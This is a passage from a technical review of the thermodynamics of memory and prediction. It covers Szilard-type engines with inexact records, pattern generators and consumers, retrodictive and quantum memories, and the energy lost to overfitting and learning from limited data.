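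To save work, the error has to enter while the engine writes the record. An engine that makes a perfect copy and lets heat corrupt it afterwards has already done the work of making a perfect copy. Still and Daimer describe a memory that introduces the error during writing, a second one-molecule box with a sliding partition. To write a copy that errs 20% of the time, the engine inserts the partition so that 80% of the memory box lies on the side matching x, then slides it slowly to the middle. Four times in five the molecule is on the larger side, and compressing it takes 0.470 kT of work. Otherwise it is on the smaller side, and its expansion returns 0.916 kT. The average work is 0.193 kT, which is exactly kT times the information stored. When x is uninformative, as in the middle of the box of thirds, the engine inserts the partition halfway and leaves it there. Thermal motion determines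 which side the molecule is on, so writing this random record takes no work.

The same applies to summarising. *Information Efficiency of Scientific Automation* (2025), which studies the energy used by automated experiments, notes that the energy needed for memory depends on the representation stored, so an agent can save energy by compressing an outcome before storing it. An instrument that stores the full reading and summarises it later saves nothing, unless it can undo the full copy while the thing it measured is still unchanged.

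How much an inexact copy improves on an exact one depends heavily on the temperatures. A copy can return more energy than it takes to make only if T/T′ is below 0.64, and an exact copy does so only below 0.53. Between those limits, only an inexact copy gives a net gain. When T′ is ten times T, the best error rate is about one in 40 million, so some error is still optimal in principle, but the difference is negligible in practice.

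### Walls at an angle

Still and Daimer wanted the simplest change to Szilard's engine that would force it to make inferences, and chose to insert the wall at an angle. The engine observes the molecule's horizontal position perfectly. Near the ends of the box, this position determines which side of the wall the molecule is on, but where the molecule could be above or below the slanted wall, it gives only the probability of each side. If the wall runs at 45 degrees from corner to corner of a square box, even the exact position gives only 0.193 nats of information about the side, compared with 0.693 for a vertical wall.

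At that angle, a plain left-or-right record stores a full bit, of which less than a fifth is relevant. It yields net work only if T′ is more than 5.3 times T. The best record starts to yield net work when T′/T is about 3. At that ratio, it has two states, which the engine assigns almost at random. As the ratio rises, the assignments become less random, then a third state increases the net work, and later a fourth does too. Records that sort positions into fixed intervals miss these solutions. Even with the best memory, the 45-degree engine falls more than 40% short of the Carnot efficiency at a ratio of 10, and still about 11% short at a ratio of 80.

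Still and Daimer also warn against ranking memories by the share of their contents that is relevant. By that measure the vaguest memories rank highest, although they hold almost nothing and yield almost no work. One can compare two memories that require the same energy, or two that hold the same amount of relevant information, but which memory is best overall depends on the temperature ratio.

Daimer and Still's later paper replaces the slope with steps, so that each reading is either conclusive or useless. When a third of the readings are useless, their engine is equivalent to the box of thirds, and its best records can be described almost completely. Below a ratio of 1.5, it is best to remember nothing. Between 1.5 and 2, the best record has two states. It assigns the middle third to one of them by coin toss and occasionally records an end third wrongly as well. Above 2, the best record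 has three states, and the third state means "do nothing".

A memory state that leads to no action is useful because it lets the engine move the wall only after a conclusive reading. The best record also assigns some conclusive readings to this "do nothing" state, because this reduces the energy the memory needs.

| T′/T | Net work, exact "which third" record | Net work, best record | Conclusive readings it ignores |
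|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.174 kT | 0.057 kT | 50% |
| 3 | 0.288 kT | 0.384 kT | 17% |
| 5 | 1.212 kT | 1.233 kT | 3% |

Ignoring half of the good evidence turns a loss into a gain at a ratio of 2, but adds less than 2% at a ratio of 5. Daimer and Still found the same pattern when they allowed only records that sort readings into fixed intervals. When 40% of readings are useless, such records can't produce a net gain below a ratio of about 2.2, whereas the best record can from 1.67. The difference is almost gone by a ratio of 5.

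These calculations leave out the energy needed to find the best record. Daimer and Still assume that a computer solves the problem once and the engine then runs for an unlimited number of cycles, so the computation adds a negligible amount of energy per cycle. That is reasonable for a box that never changes, but an engine in changing surroundings would have to solve the problem again after each change, and the computation could easily use more energy than the refined record saves. The calculations also assume that the engines move infinitely slowly. Still and Daimer expect incomplete knowledge to change the trade-off between power and efficiency, but they leave that calculation to later work.

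Later papers examine how often an engine should measure. *Optimal feedback control under stepwise equilibration and partial observation* (2026) considers a controller that measures, acts and clears its memory N times during one task. The energy lost in moving the system shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but every cycle needs a new record, so the minimum energy needed for memory grows in proportion to N. Beyond some number of cycles, adding another uses more energy than it saves. *Optimal Control of a Mesoscopic Information Engine* (2026) accounts for the energy used by measurement in an engine that observes a particle imperfectly and shifts the trap holding it. The paper derives the best measurement schedule for a yes-or-no sensor and the speeds above which drag uses up all the energy the engine gains.

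### Other ways for knowledge to pay

The engine applies to more than the few things that benefit from knowledge by running between two heat baths, because Daimer and Still show how to turn any yes-or-no decision under uncertainty into a Szilard box. They sort the possible observations by how strongly each favours "yes" and shape the wall to follow those probabilities, so the box has the same statistics as the original decision.

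The work the engine extracts is proportional to its relevant information because the engine can hedge. When its guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, it stops the wall with 10% of the box still to go. Many real decisions don't allow this. Suppose a correct guess of y yields a fixed energy V and a wrong guess yields nothing. A note of how reliable the guess is would be relevant information, and the engine could turn it into work, but it doesn't help someone who has to guess and would make the same guess without it.

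Still's lecture points to the theory for such cases. If a utility is given, one replaces the work term with it and minimises memory for a given level of utility, which is the problem that Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory solves. For the binary example, with y matching x 90% of the time, the best error rate for the copy works out as

1/(1 + exp(0.8 V/kT)).

With a prize of 1 kT, the best copy is wrong 31% of the time and gains 0.078 kT per guess after subtracting the energy the memory requires. A perfect copy would lose 0.293 kT, so an inexact memory can still beat an exact one. This case differs from the engine in two ways. There is only one temperature, because the energy comes from the prize and not from the heat bath. There is also no break-even point. Some memory is worth having however small the prize is, because a slight correlation with x improves the odds in proportion to its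 strength, while the energy it requires grows only as the square of that strength.

When the prize is larger, there is less reason to tolerate errors in the memory, as with the hotter bath. For a prize of 20 kT, roughly the energy that one molecule of ATP releases, the best error rate is about one in nine million. The energy cost of memory is then almost no reason to record a distinction relevant to y less accurately.

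It still gives a reason to drop distinctions that don't improve prediction. Recording the molecule's position in the box of thirds to one part in a thousand takes 6.9 nats instead of 1.1. The additional 5.8 kT per cycle does not improve the guess about the wall. That is a large fraction of the gain if a correct guess yields 20 kT, but negligible if it yields a million kT.

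## Does the smallest predictive memory waste the least energy?

Each cycle of Still's engines starts with a new box, so nothing recorded in one cycle is useful in the next. Many environments have structure over time, and a device can exploit it only by keeping information from earlier steps. Physicists often model such an environment as a tape, a long row of cells that each hold a symbol such as 0 or 1. A device with a memory moves along the tape and acts on one cell at a time. All symbols have the same energy, so the minimum work depends only on entropy.

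A pattern consumer delivers work by turning the predictable symbols on a patterned tape into random ones. A pattern generator uses work to turn random symbols into a pattern. In *Thermodynamics of complexity and pattern manipulation*, Garner, Thompson and colleagues (2015) join the two in a loop, so that the consumer runs on the tape the generator writes. They liken a device that consumes one pattern and writes another to a lion, which breaks down the structure of an antelope to build its own.

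Their main example is the perturbed coin. At every tick, someone shakes a box with a coin in it, the coin turns over with some probability, and the tape records which side is up. When that probability is 0.1, the signal is the same one that the bead in two dips followed. Each symbol on its own is a fair coin toss, with 0.693 nats of uncertainty. Given all the earlier symbols, the uncertainty falls to 0.325 nats, which is the pattern's entropy rate, h. The difference is 0.368 nats, so a consumer can extract at most 0.368 kT per symbol, and a generator must use at least that much.

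### Causal states

A device that predicts the tape doesn't need to remember everything it has read. If two pasts give the same probabilities for every possible future, it can treat them alike. The resulting groups of pasts are called causal states. The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state, so the states and the transitions between them form a machine called the ε-machine.

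A tape of independent coin tosses has one causal state, so predicting it takes no memory. The perturbed coin has two, "last symbol heads" and "last symbol tails", because earlier symbols add nothing to the forecast. Among memories that depend only on the past and predict as well as the whole past, the causal states have the lowest entropy. The information bottleneck can reach a lower entropy only by giving up some accuracy.

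Even this smallest memory usually holds more information about the past than the past shares with the future. The coin's causal state holds 0.693 nats, but the past and future of the tape share only 0.368. The surplus of 0.325 nats is the pattern's crypticity. A predictor can't drop this surplus, because it must keep heads and tails fully distinct to get the odds of the next symbol right, even though no later symbol will show for certain whether the coin was heads or tails.

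### Consumers and the price of acting locally

A consumer of the perturbed coin keeps the last symbol it read in memory. At each new cell, it first swaps the contents of the cell and the memory, which takes no energy because a swap is reversible. The memory now holds the new symbol and the cell holds the old one, and the two match 90% of the time. Using the memory as a guide, the consumer lets the cell become random and extracts 0.368 kT, the most the pattern allows. The consumer has nothing to erase, because the swap has already updated the memory.

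A consumer without a memory extracts no work from the same tape, because each symbol on its own is random. It also destroys the correlation between each symbol and the rest of the tape, and so loses the work this correlation could have provided.

Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2017), in *Above and Beyond the Landauer Bound*, derived the size of this loss for any operation on one part of a correlated whole. Suppose a device changes a part from A to C and leaves the rest, B, alone. If it makes no use of B, it needs work of at least kT(H[A] − H[C]). A device that could use the whole system would need only kT(H[A,B] − H[C,B]). The difference is

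modularity dissipation = kT × (I[A;B] − I[C;B]).

The name refers to computers built from separate modules, each of which processes its own data and ignores correlations with data in the others. Loomis and Crutchfield (2020), in *Thermodynamically-Efficient Local Computation and the Inefficiency of Quantum Memory Compression*, give the minimal example of two bits that are always equal. Resetting one takes kT ln 2 of energy only if the device can't access the other. Working slowly doesn't help, because the loss depends on which data the device can access. The 2012 theorem has the same form, with the signal as the part that changes and the device's state as the rest.

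For a consumer, the rest is the tape still to come. The loss at each step is kT times the difference between the information that the old memory and the current symbol together contain about the coming tape and the information that the new memory contains about it. A consumer therefore loses work whenever its new memory drops some of that predictive information. Boyd and colleagues proved that the loss is zero at every step if and only if the memory always contains everything the past symbols reveal about the future ones. The consumer starts with no information about the tape, so if its first step loses nothing, its memory must then contain all that the first symbol reveals about the rest. If the second step also loses nothing, the memory must contain all that the first two symbols reveal, and so on.

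This is the principle of requisite complexity. A device can harvest all the available work only if its memory matches the predictive structure of its environment. Boyd and colleagues illustrate the principle with the Golden Mean process, in which a 1 is always followed by a 0, and a 0 is followed by either symbol with equal probability. In this environment, the two-state predictive agent of Fiderer and colleagues extracted all the available work, 0.231 kT per round. A device without memory can exploit only the greater frequency of 0s, so it wastes 0.174 kT of the 0.231 kT.

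The principle requires a consumer's memory to be predictive but gives no reason for it to be small. Garner and colleagues found that a consumer extracts the same work with any predictive memory. A consumer that keeps the last ten coin symbols shifts them one place at each step and passes the oldest back to the tape. That symbol still matches its neighbour 90% of the time, so randomising it yields the same 0.368 kT. The nine extra symbols don't improve prediction, but carrying them takes no energy.

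Memory can also fail to help when the device can't read the symbols reliably. *A Demon that remembers* (Huang, 2026) studies a perturbed coin that outputs one of two quantum states. The states overlap, so no measurement can always tell them apart. A classical memory lets an agent extract more work only for some combinations of flip probability and overlap. Letting the agent handle longer blocks of the tape increased the work extracted but did not change which combinations benefit from memory.

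### What a generator pays for

The obvious way to generate the perturbed coin is to remember the last symbol written. The generator takes a random cell and makes it match the memory 90% of the time, which uses 0.368 kT. It must then replace the old symbol in memory with the new one. Given the new symbol, 0.325 nats of uncertainty about the old one remain, so erasing the old symbol uses another 0.325 kT. The total is 0.693 kT, or kT ln 2, nearly twice what the pattern requires.

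The old symbol is still on the tape, one cell back. If the generator could reach that cell, it could use the symbol to clear its memory without dissipating energy, as with any record that has a perfect copy. But the generator has moved on, so the 0.325 kT is another case of modularity dissipation. Consumers avoid it because they move information from the tape into memory, whereas this generator has to leave one copy on the tape and keep another.

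Garner (2021), in *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models*, proved what the excess amounts to for any pattern and any memory. The steps are short when the generator writes one symbol at a time. Let R be the memory before a step, R′ the memory afterwards and Y the symbol written. The cell starts out random, with ln 2 nats of entropy, so Landauer's principle gives

work ≥ kT × (H[R] + ln 2 − H[R′,Y]).

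Once the generator has settled into a steady routine, H[R] equals H[R′], and the bound becomes

work ≥ kT × (ln 2 − H[Y|R′]).

The pattern itself accounts for kT(ln 2 − h), which leaves

excess = kT × (h − H[Y|R′]).

The entropy rate h is the uncertainty about a symbol given all earlier symbols. It is also the uncertainty given all later symbols, because a long stretch of tape has the same entropy whichever way one reads it. The generator produces the later symbols from R′ alone, so once R′ is known, they add no information about Y. Therefore

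excess = kT × (H[Y|later symbols] − H[Y|R′, later symbols]).

The difference in brackets is the information about the newly written symbol that the memory has stored and that cannot be recovered from the rest of the tape. In a steady routine, the memory must lose as much of this kind of information per step as it gains. This gives Garner's theorem, that the excess is kT times the information about the past that the memory has just discarded and that never appears in the pattern's future.

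### Agreement with the 2012 bound

When the memory depends only on the past, h equals H[Y|R], and the excess becomes

kT × (I[R′;Y] − I[R;Y]).

The first term is the memory's information about the symbol just written, and the second is its information about the symbol to be written next. Their difference is the nonpredictive information of the 2012 theorem, although that theorem concerns a device that only follows a signal. Garner and colleagues note the coincidence, since the two derivations have little in common.

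Garner's later paper allows a closer comparison by defining a forecaster, a device that reads the tape without changing it and always holds enough information to continue the pattern correctly. The forecaster's minimum work per symbol is exactly kT times its nonpredictive information. All of that work is wasted, because the tape ends as it began. For the perturbed coin, this is 0.325 kT per symbol. The bead that copied the same signal with a 5% error rate lost 0.206 kT each time the signal moved. It lost less because it held less information, but it also predicted less well.

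The two results overlap, but neither contains the other. Still and colleagues include devices that predict badly, whereas Garner considers only forecasters, which must predict as well as the past allows. Garner's forecasters can read several symbols at once, which Still and colleagues do not allow.

### Writing the next symbol in advance

Garner and colleagues concluded in their earlier paper that "simpler is thermodynamically better". Among generators whose memory depends only on the past, the one that stores only the causal states wastes the least energy. The advantage is clearest when the generator writes in batches. A generator that stores only the last coin symbol and writes ten symbols at a time wastes 0.325 kT per batch, or 0.033 kT per symbol. One that stores the last ten symbols wastes ten times as much.

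But a generator's memory need not depend only on the past. Because the generator produces the symbols, it can draw one at random before it has to write it. Garner calls a machine that does this a delay-buffer generator. An ε-machine inside it runs some number of steps ahead, and a buffer stores the symbols until the generator writes them.

For the perturbed coin, a delay of one symbol is enough. The memory holds the next symbol to be written. At each step the generator swaps this symbol with the random one in the cell. It then adjusts the random symbol, now in memory, so that 90% of the time it matches the one just written, which takes 0.368 kT. The memory is then ready for the next cell, and nothing needs to be cleared.

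| What the memory holds | Memory (nats) | Work per symbol | Waste per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last symbol written | 0.693 | 0.693 kT | 0.325 kT |
| Last two symbols written | 1.018 | 0.693 kT | 0.325 kT |
| Next symbol to write | 0.693 | 0.368 kT | 0 |
| Next two symbols to write | 1.018 | 0.368 kT | 0 |

The efficient generator avoids the waste by holding something different in memory, and it needs no more memory than the wasteful one. In general, a machine with a one-symbol buffer would have to store the symbol in addition to the causal state, but here the symbol already determines the causal state, so the machine uses only two states.

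For other patterns, the efficient memory is larger. Suppose a tape alternates between a fair coin toss and a faulty copy of it, which is correct half the time and otherwise a dash. A predictive generator stores the toss, which takes 0.693 nats, until it has written the copy. Half the time the copy is a dash and the stored toss goes unused, so the generator wastes half of kT ln 2, or 0.347 kT, per pair. An efficient generator randomly chooses the copy before writing the toss. If the copy is a dash, it writes a fresh toss, and otherwise it writes the matching toss. It then has to store which of three symbols comes next, which takes 1.040 nats. The additional 0.347 nats of memory eliminates the waste.

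The delay needed for zero waste is called the pattern's cryptic order. It is one for the perturbed coin and infinite for the Nemo process. Garner calculated that each increase in the buffer's length reduces the Nemo generator's waste, although no finite buffer eliminates it. For any pattern with a finite number of causal states, a long enough buffer can make the waste arbitrarily small.

Consumers and forecasters can't use the same method, because something else produces their symbols. Garner shows that a consumer would break the second law if it had information about coming symbols beyond what the past reveals. In a loop that connects a buffered generator to a predictive consumer, the generator uses 0.368 kT for each coin symbol and the consumer returns the same amount, so the net work is zero. If a consumer could extract more than that, the loop would turn heat from a single bath into work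 indefinitely.

### Inferring the previous state

The buffered generator wastes no energy because each step writes the old memory state to the tape as the new symbol, so that state can always be recovered. In the generator that remembers the last symbol, the new state and the new symbol are the same, and neither determines the previous state.

Boyd and colleagues proved that a generator wastes no energy if it is retrodictive, the time-reverse of predictive. A predictive memory summarises the past to forecast the future, whereas a retrodictive memory contains only what the future symbols reveal about the past ones. An observer could not have such a memory, but a generator can because it controls the future of the tape.

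For the Golden Mean process, the ε-machine wastes 0.462 kT per symbol and the retrodictive generator wastes none. Boyd and colleagues also built a family of generators between these two that all write the same pattern. The waste fell steadily as the memory's information about the past decreased. They conjectured that retrodiction is necessary for zero waste as well as sufficient.

Loomis and Crutchfield proved the conjecture. Their test first merges any memory states that imply the same probabilities for the past symbols. The generator then wastes nothing if and only if the new state and the symbol just written always determine the old state. Every waste-free generator can therefore be reduced to the smallest retrodictive machine, and any generator with less memory than that machine must waste energy. A pattern can need more memory for retrodiction than for prediction, as the faulty copies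 do, so the smallest predictive memory may be too small to avoid waste.

These minimum figures apply to slow operation and a generator built for a known pattern. They also don't account for the size of the device, so an engineer might reasonably accept some waste when memory is limited.

### Compressed quantum memories

Quantum physics allows a predictive memory to be smaller than the causal states. A classical memory must keep two causal states fully distinct even if their forecasts overlap, but a quantum memory can store them as overlapping quantum states, which no measurement can tell apart with certainty. The usual measure of a quantum memory's size is the von Neumann entropy, the quantum counterpart of H. *Quantum-Enhanced Inference of Conditional Future Probabilities with Reduced Memory Cost* (2026) uses it alongside the entropy of the causal states.

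For the perturbed coin, the standard quantum encoding reduces the memory from the classical predictor's 0.693 nats to 0.500 nats. The past and future still share 0.368 nats, so the surplus falls from 0.325 to 0.132 nats and the minimum waste from 0.325 kT to 0.132 kT per symbol. The quantum encoding still wastes more than the classical generator that stores the next symbol, which wastes nothing.

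Loomis and Crutchfield proved that this shortfall is general for two families of quantum generator, one that compresses predictive memories and one that compresses retrodictive ones. In both, a generator that uses less memory than its classical counterpart always wastes some energy, so compressing an efficient retrodictive generator makes it wasteful. A generator in these families can avoid waste only for certain patterns, and then its memory states are fully distinguishable and it saves no memory. Loomis and Crutchfield left open whether wider classes of quantum generator face the same restriction.

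*Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* (Thompson, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to report the opposite. It studies agents that receive a stream of questions and must answer each one before the next arrives. The right answer can depend on earlier questions and answers. An agent that saw all the questions first could in principle waste nothing. The best classical agent that answers as it goes wastes kT times the nonpredictive information in its memory, which here is the information the memory holds about the latest question and answer minus the information it holds about the next pair.

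In their example, Bob repeatedly asks Alice one of two yes-or-no questions, chosen at random. If he repeats the last question, she must repeat her answer. Otherwise, her answer must be random. A classical Alice remembers the last question and answer, which takes two bits. Only half a bit of this helps predict the next exchange, so she wastes 1.5 kT ln 2, or 1.04 kT, per question. A quantum Alice can store the four possible question-and-answer pairs in a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, and wastes 0.5 kT ln 2, or 0.35 kT, per question.

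Thompson and colleagues also found the exact condition for a quantum advantage. There must be two causal states that no series of questions can distinguish with certainty, and the recent exchanges must affect how likely the agent is to be in one of them. In some tasks the advantage has no upper limit. For example, when agents track a particle that wanders around a ring and sometimes jumps, the gap between classical and quantum agents keeps growing as the required precision increases.

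The two papers do not conflict. Thompson and colleagues compare quantum agents with classical agents whose memory depends only on the past, and Loomis and Crutchfield also say that quantum memories have an advantage over classical predictors. Neither paper describes a compressed quantum memory that wastes no energy, and Thompson and colleagues state that their quantum agents still dissipate some. Their minimum figures apply to many agents whose used-up energy stores are reset together and slowly, and they leave experimental tests to future work.

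The restriction to memories that depend only on the past also matters in the Alice example. A classical Alice could choose her answers to both questions in advance. When Bob asks one, she gives the stored answer and keeps it, then redraws the other answer at random. By Thompson and colleagues' general formula for the minimum work, she wastes 0.5 kT ln 2 per question, the same as the quantum Alice, but she needs two bits of memory instead of one qubit.

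## What does it cost to learn a predictive model from limited data?

The minimum losses of pattern consumers and generators are calculated on the assumption that the designer knows the pattern's exact probabilities. Probabilities estimated from a finite sample are slightly wrong, and the errors reduce the work an engine extracts. Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues (2024) calculated this loss in *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* and found that an engine fitted too closely to its sample can lose energy without limit when it runs on new data.

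### Work as a measure of fit

Suppose a tape cell holds heads or tails, which have the same energy, and an engine's model gives each symbol y the probability q(y). The engine can extract work in two steps:

1. It suddenly raises the energy of each symbol y to −kT ln q(y), so the less likely symbol goes higher. This takes −kT ln q(y) of work, where y is the symbol the cell actually holds.
2. It slowly brings both energies back to zero while the bath moves the cell between heads and tails. This returns kT ln 2, whichever symbol the cell held at first.

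The net work is kT(ln 2 + ln q(y)). Szilard's box yields the same work when the wall stops with a fraction q(y) of the box on the molecule's side.

An engine with a memory can use a different q at each cell, depending on the symbols it has already read. The logarithms add up along the tape, and the probabilities multiply to give the model's probability for the whole sequence. For L binary symbols,

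work = kT × (ln P(sequence) + L ln 2).

The first term, ln P(sequence), is the log-likelihood, which statisticians use to measure how well a model fits data. The second term is the same for every model. The engine that extracts the most work from a given sequence is therefore the one whose model makes that sequence most probable, so finding it is the same problem as maximum-likelihood estimation. This holds for ideal engines, which run slowly and waste nothing when their model is right.

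### The price of a wrong model

If the true probabilities are p, the average work per symbol is

kT × (ln 2 − H − D[p‖q]),

where H is the entropy of p. A perfect model would extract kT(ln 2 − H), so a wrong model wastes kT times the relative entropy between the truth and the model. This waste is the mismatch cost. Boyd and colleagues credit the general result to earlier work by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert and by Paul Riechers and Mile Gu.

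The table applies the formula to a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

| Model's probability of heads | Work if heads | Work if tails | Average per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.470 kT | −0.916 kT | 0.331 kT |
| 0.9 | 0.588 kT | −1.609 kT | 0.368 kT |
| 0.99 | 0.683 kT | −3.912 kT | 0.224 kT |
| 1 | 0.693 kT | unlimited loss | unlimited loss |

Suppose an engine's designer sees three tosses and all three are heads, which happens 73% of the time. The maximum-likelihood model then gives heads a probability of 1. An engine using this model gains more energy on every head than one using the true model, but at the first tail it has to lift the cell to an infinitely high energy. A real device could not do this. If it could raise a level by at most 20 kT, it would lose an average of 1.31 kT per toss, more than three times what an engine using the true model gains.

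Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids the problem by adding one to each count before calculating the fractions. Three heads and no tails become four and one, so the model gives heads a probability of 0.8. After only three observations, it yields 0.331 kT per toss, 90% of the maximum.

### Overfitting with a memory

A memory makes the problem worse, because each memory state needs its own probabilities and is fitted to only part of the data. Boyd and colleagues showed this with a randomly generated source that can produce any sequence of 0s and 1s. They generated 100 symbols and looked for the best engines with one, two and three memory states. Predicting the source perfectly takes five causal states, so none of these engines could match it exactly.

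An engine's wiring determines which memory state follows each combination of state and symbol. For a given wiring, the best probability for a symbol in each state is the fraction of times that symbol appeared there. If a state received eight symbols and six were 0s, it should give 0 a probability of 75%. Boyd and colleagues therefore checked every possible wiring and kept the engine that extracted the most work. They repeated the search for the first symbol, the first two, and so on up to all 100.

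On the training data, more memory never reduced the work extracted, because a larger engine can always copy a smaller one. When the training sequence was shorter than about 20 symbols, the engines often extracted kT ln 2 per symbol, the most a binary symbol can provide, and their models predicted the whole sequence with certainty. An engine with unlimited memory could do the same for a sequence of any length by storing it symbol by symbol. This does not violate the second law, which limits only the average over many sequences.

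Boyd and colleagues then calculated how much work each engine would extract per symbol from unlimited new data. When trained on up to about 50 symbols, the three-state engine had an infinite loss, because at least one of its states had never received one of the symbols and so gave it a probability of zero. After about 100 symbols, the same engine extracted nearly all the available work and did better than the smaller ones. A memory as complex as the source is therefore best when the engine's probabilities are right, but a smaller memory can be better when there is too little data to estimate them.

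### Two physical costs that limit overfitting

Statisticians reduce overfitting by regularization, which usually means penalising complex models during training. Boyd and colleagues proposed two penalties with a physical origin.

The first is the energy needed to prepare the engine. Suppose someone confines a cell to the symbol y and then lets it relax to the model's probabilities. The relaxation dissipates −kT ln q(y), which is large for improbable symbols and infinite for a symbol with zero probability. Boyd and colleagues add up this loss over every symbol in every memory state and subtract the total from the training work. For the coin that landed heads three times, the result is

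kT × (3 ln 2 + 4 ln q + ln(1 − q)),

where q is the model's probability of heads. The maximum is at q = 4/5, as in Laplace's rule. Even this best engine has a net loss of 0.42 kT after training, because three tosses don't repay the preparation, but on average it recovers the loss within two more tosses.

The second penalty arises because an engine may start in the wrong memory state. It then wastes energy until the symbols it reads synchronize it with the source, a process Boyd and colleagues call autocorrection. They assume that the engine is equally likely to start in any of its states and average the training work over all starting states.

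For example, the two-state engine for the perturbed coin reaches the right state after reading one symbol. If it starts in a random state, it wastes 0.511 kT on that symbol when the coin turns over with probability 0.1, but only 0.020 kT when the probability is 0.4, because the two states then make similar predictions. This penalty therefore depends on how much the states' predictions differ, not just on the number of states. A model whose states make sharply different predictions has to fit the data much better to be worth choosing.

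Boyd and colleagues tested the penalties on 200 sequences of 50 symbols from the five-state source. Three-state engines with no penalty extracted the most work in training but did worst on new data, while engines with both penalties did the opposite. In further tests with 4 to 128 symbols, only engines with both penalties consistently did better with more memory. Because some losses were infinite, the team averaged exp(W/kT), where W is the work per symbol. An infinite loss counts as zero on this scale, so the averages understate how bad the worst engines are.

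They also tried two sources that need only two states. In the Even Process, 0s come in blocks of even length, and the Noisy Even Process occasionally breaks this rule. A third memory state usually reduced the work on new data, but only slightly when both penalties were used. The noisy source was much harder to learn, because the rare exceptions have a large effect on the work and a short sample often contains none. For the Even Process, the preparation penalty alone worked about as well as both together, and perhaps slightly better.

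Only part of this method follows from the physics. The loss when a confined cell relaxes is a derived result, and so is the waste of an engine that starts out of step. But nothing requires anyone to prepare the engine by confining cells and releasing them, since slowly adjusting the energy levels need not dissipate anything. The researchers also chose to include the loss exactly once for each symbol in each state. A different weight changes the number added to each count, and the result depends on it. For the 90% coin after three heads:

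| Added to each count | Model's probability of heads | Average work per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unlimited loss |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.365 kT |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.331 kT |
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.265 kT |
| 10 | 0.565 | 0.096 kT |

Adding 0.5 works better than adding 1 for this coin, but a larger number would be better for a fair coin that happened to land heads three times. The uniform starting state is also a choice, and an engine that always starts in a single suitable state avoids the second penalty. The results support the claim that penalties of this form greatly reduce overfitting in engines with up to three states, which is narrower than Boyd and colleagues' conclusion that physical constraints prevent it. The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to search the candidates. Each engine randomises the tape it reads, so physically testing each candidate would take a fresh copy of the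 training data.

### Learning while extracting work

An engine that learns during use loses work to its early mistakes. Suppose a coin engine applies Laplace's rule from the first toss, starting at 50% and updating after each result. On average, it extracts about 2.1 kT less than an engine with the true model over 100 tosses, 3.2 kT less over 1,000 and 4.4 kT less over 10,000. The loss grows slowly because after n tosses the remaining error wastes about kT/(2n) on the next one. An engine with the true model extracts 37 kT over 100 tosses and 3,681 kT over 10,000, so as a share of that work, the loss falls from 6% to 0.1%.

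In sequential decision theory, a learner's regret is the total reward it misses compared with the best strategy. If the reward is work, the regret is dissipated energy.

The coin engine records every toss whatever its model, so it has no trade-off between learning and extracting work. Quantum systems can have one, because the way an agent extracts work also determines what it learns. Lumbreras Zarapico (2025), in *Bandits roaming Hilbert space*, studied an agent that receives many qubits, all in the same unknown pure (zero-entropy) state. To extract all the available work, the agent has to match its procedure to that state.

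An agent can measure m of the T copies first and then extract work from the rest. It gives up the work from the m copies it measures, and its remaining error wastes an amount of work roughly proportional to 1/m on each of the others. Ignoring constant factors, the total loss is m + T/m, which is smallest when m is √T, so the loss grows as √T.

Lumbreras Zarapico's adaptive agent extracts work from every copy and uses the yields to improve its procedure. As the procedure approaches the right one, the yields become less random and small errors become easier to detect. The cumulative loss then grows only as a power of the logarithm of T, the number of copies. In simulations of this method, Huang fitted the loss with 38.4(log₁₀ T)² − 163, compared with 8.76√T − 74 for measuring first. In the simulation's energy units, the fitted losses are 183 for the adaptive method and 203 for measuring first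 at 1,000 copies, and 451 and 802 at 10,000 copies, so the adaptive method helps mainly in long runs.

Lumbreras, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory*, extended the approach to sources whose successive outputs are correlated through a hidden memory. The agent interacts with the source in K episodes of fixed length and carries over what it has learned. In the worst case, its cumulative dissipation grows roughly as √K, so the average dissipation per episode falls towards zero roughly as 1/√K. They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in every environment of the general class they study. In their simulations of work extraction, with episodes of three to five steps, cumulative dissipation grew much more slowly than in the worst case, as a power of log K.

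The guarantee requires the outcomes of each measurement to contain enough information to reconstruct the state of the hidden memory. The outcomes of the work-extraction procedure contain enough only if that memory is classical. Learning can also start very slowly when hidden states are hard to tell apart. Lumbreras and colleagues describe environments in which any learner's losses initially grow in proportion to the number of episodes. This initial period lasts longer when the states are harder to distinguish.

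Even an agent that knows the source's probabilities exactly may have to find out which hidden state the source is in. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2026) worked out the best strategy for such an agent when it must process each quantum system as it arrives, in *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems*. A greedy agent matches its procedure to the average state it expects, which maximises the work it extracts immediately. The best agent sometimes uses a mismatched procedure. This wastes kT times the quantum relative entropy between the expected state and the state for which the procedure is optimal, but it reveals more about the source and so increases later work.

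For a perturbed coin that emits one of two overlapping quantum states, the best agent gives up the most work when it considers both hidden states equally likely, and less as it becomes more certain. It gives up almost none if the coin flips about half the time or the two quantum states are almost identical, because the information it could gain would barely improve its forecasts. If the states do not overlap at all, the source is a classical coin, and the agent can read each symbol in full and still extract all the available work.

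### Energy used by the learning process

Regret does not include the energy needed to erase the records an agent learns from. *Entropic Efficiency of Bayesian Inference Protocols* (Shettell and Auffèves, 2026) defines the efficiency of Bayesian inference as the information gained divided by the entropy that the agent must erase from its memory. Bayesian inference updates the probability of each possibility according to how well it predicts the data. The efficiency is at most 1, and it is lower when noise from the environment enters the memory or when the memory holds information about the system that the agent can't read.

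In their example, an agent wants to know the value of one bit. Three sensor bits each record it with some error, but the agent can read only the majority vote of the three. If each sensor is wrong 10% of the time, their formulas give 0.565 nats of information from one measurement and a minimum of 0.598 kT to erase the memory, an efficiency of 95%.

Repeating the measurement makes the agent more certain, but the total information gained can't exceed 0.693 nats. If the agent erases each record without using the others, ten measurements take 5.98 kT of energy and the efficiency falls to about 12%. If it keeps all the records and erases them together, it can exploit the correlations between them, and the efficiency approaches 100% as measurements accumulate. An agent that reuses one memory has to erase each record before making the next, but it can use earlier majority votes to reduce the energy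 that erasure takes. Its efficiency levels off at about 93%.

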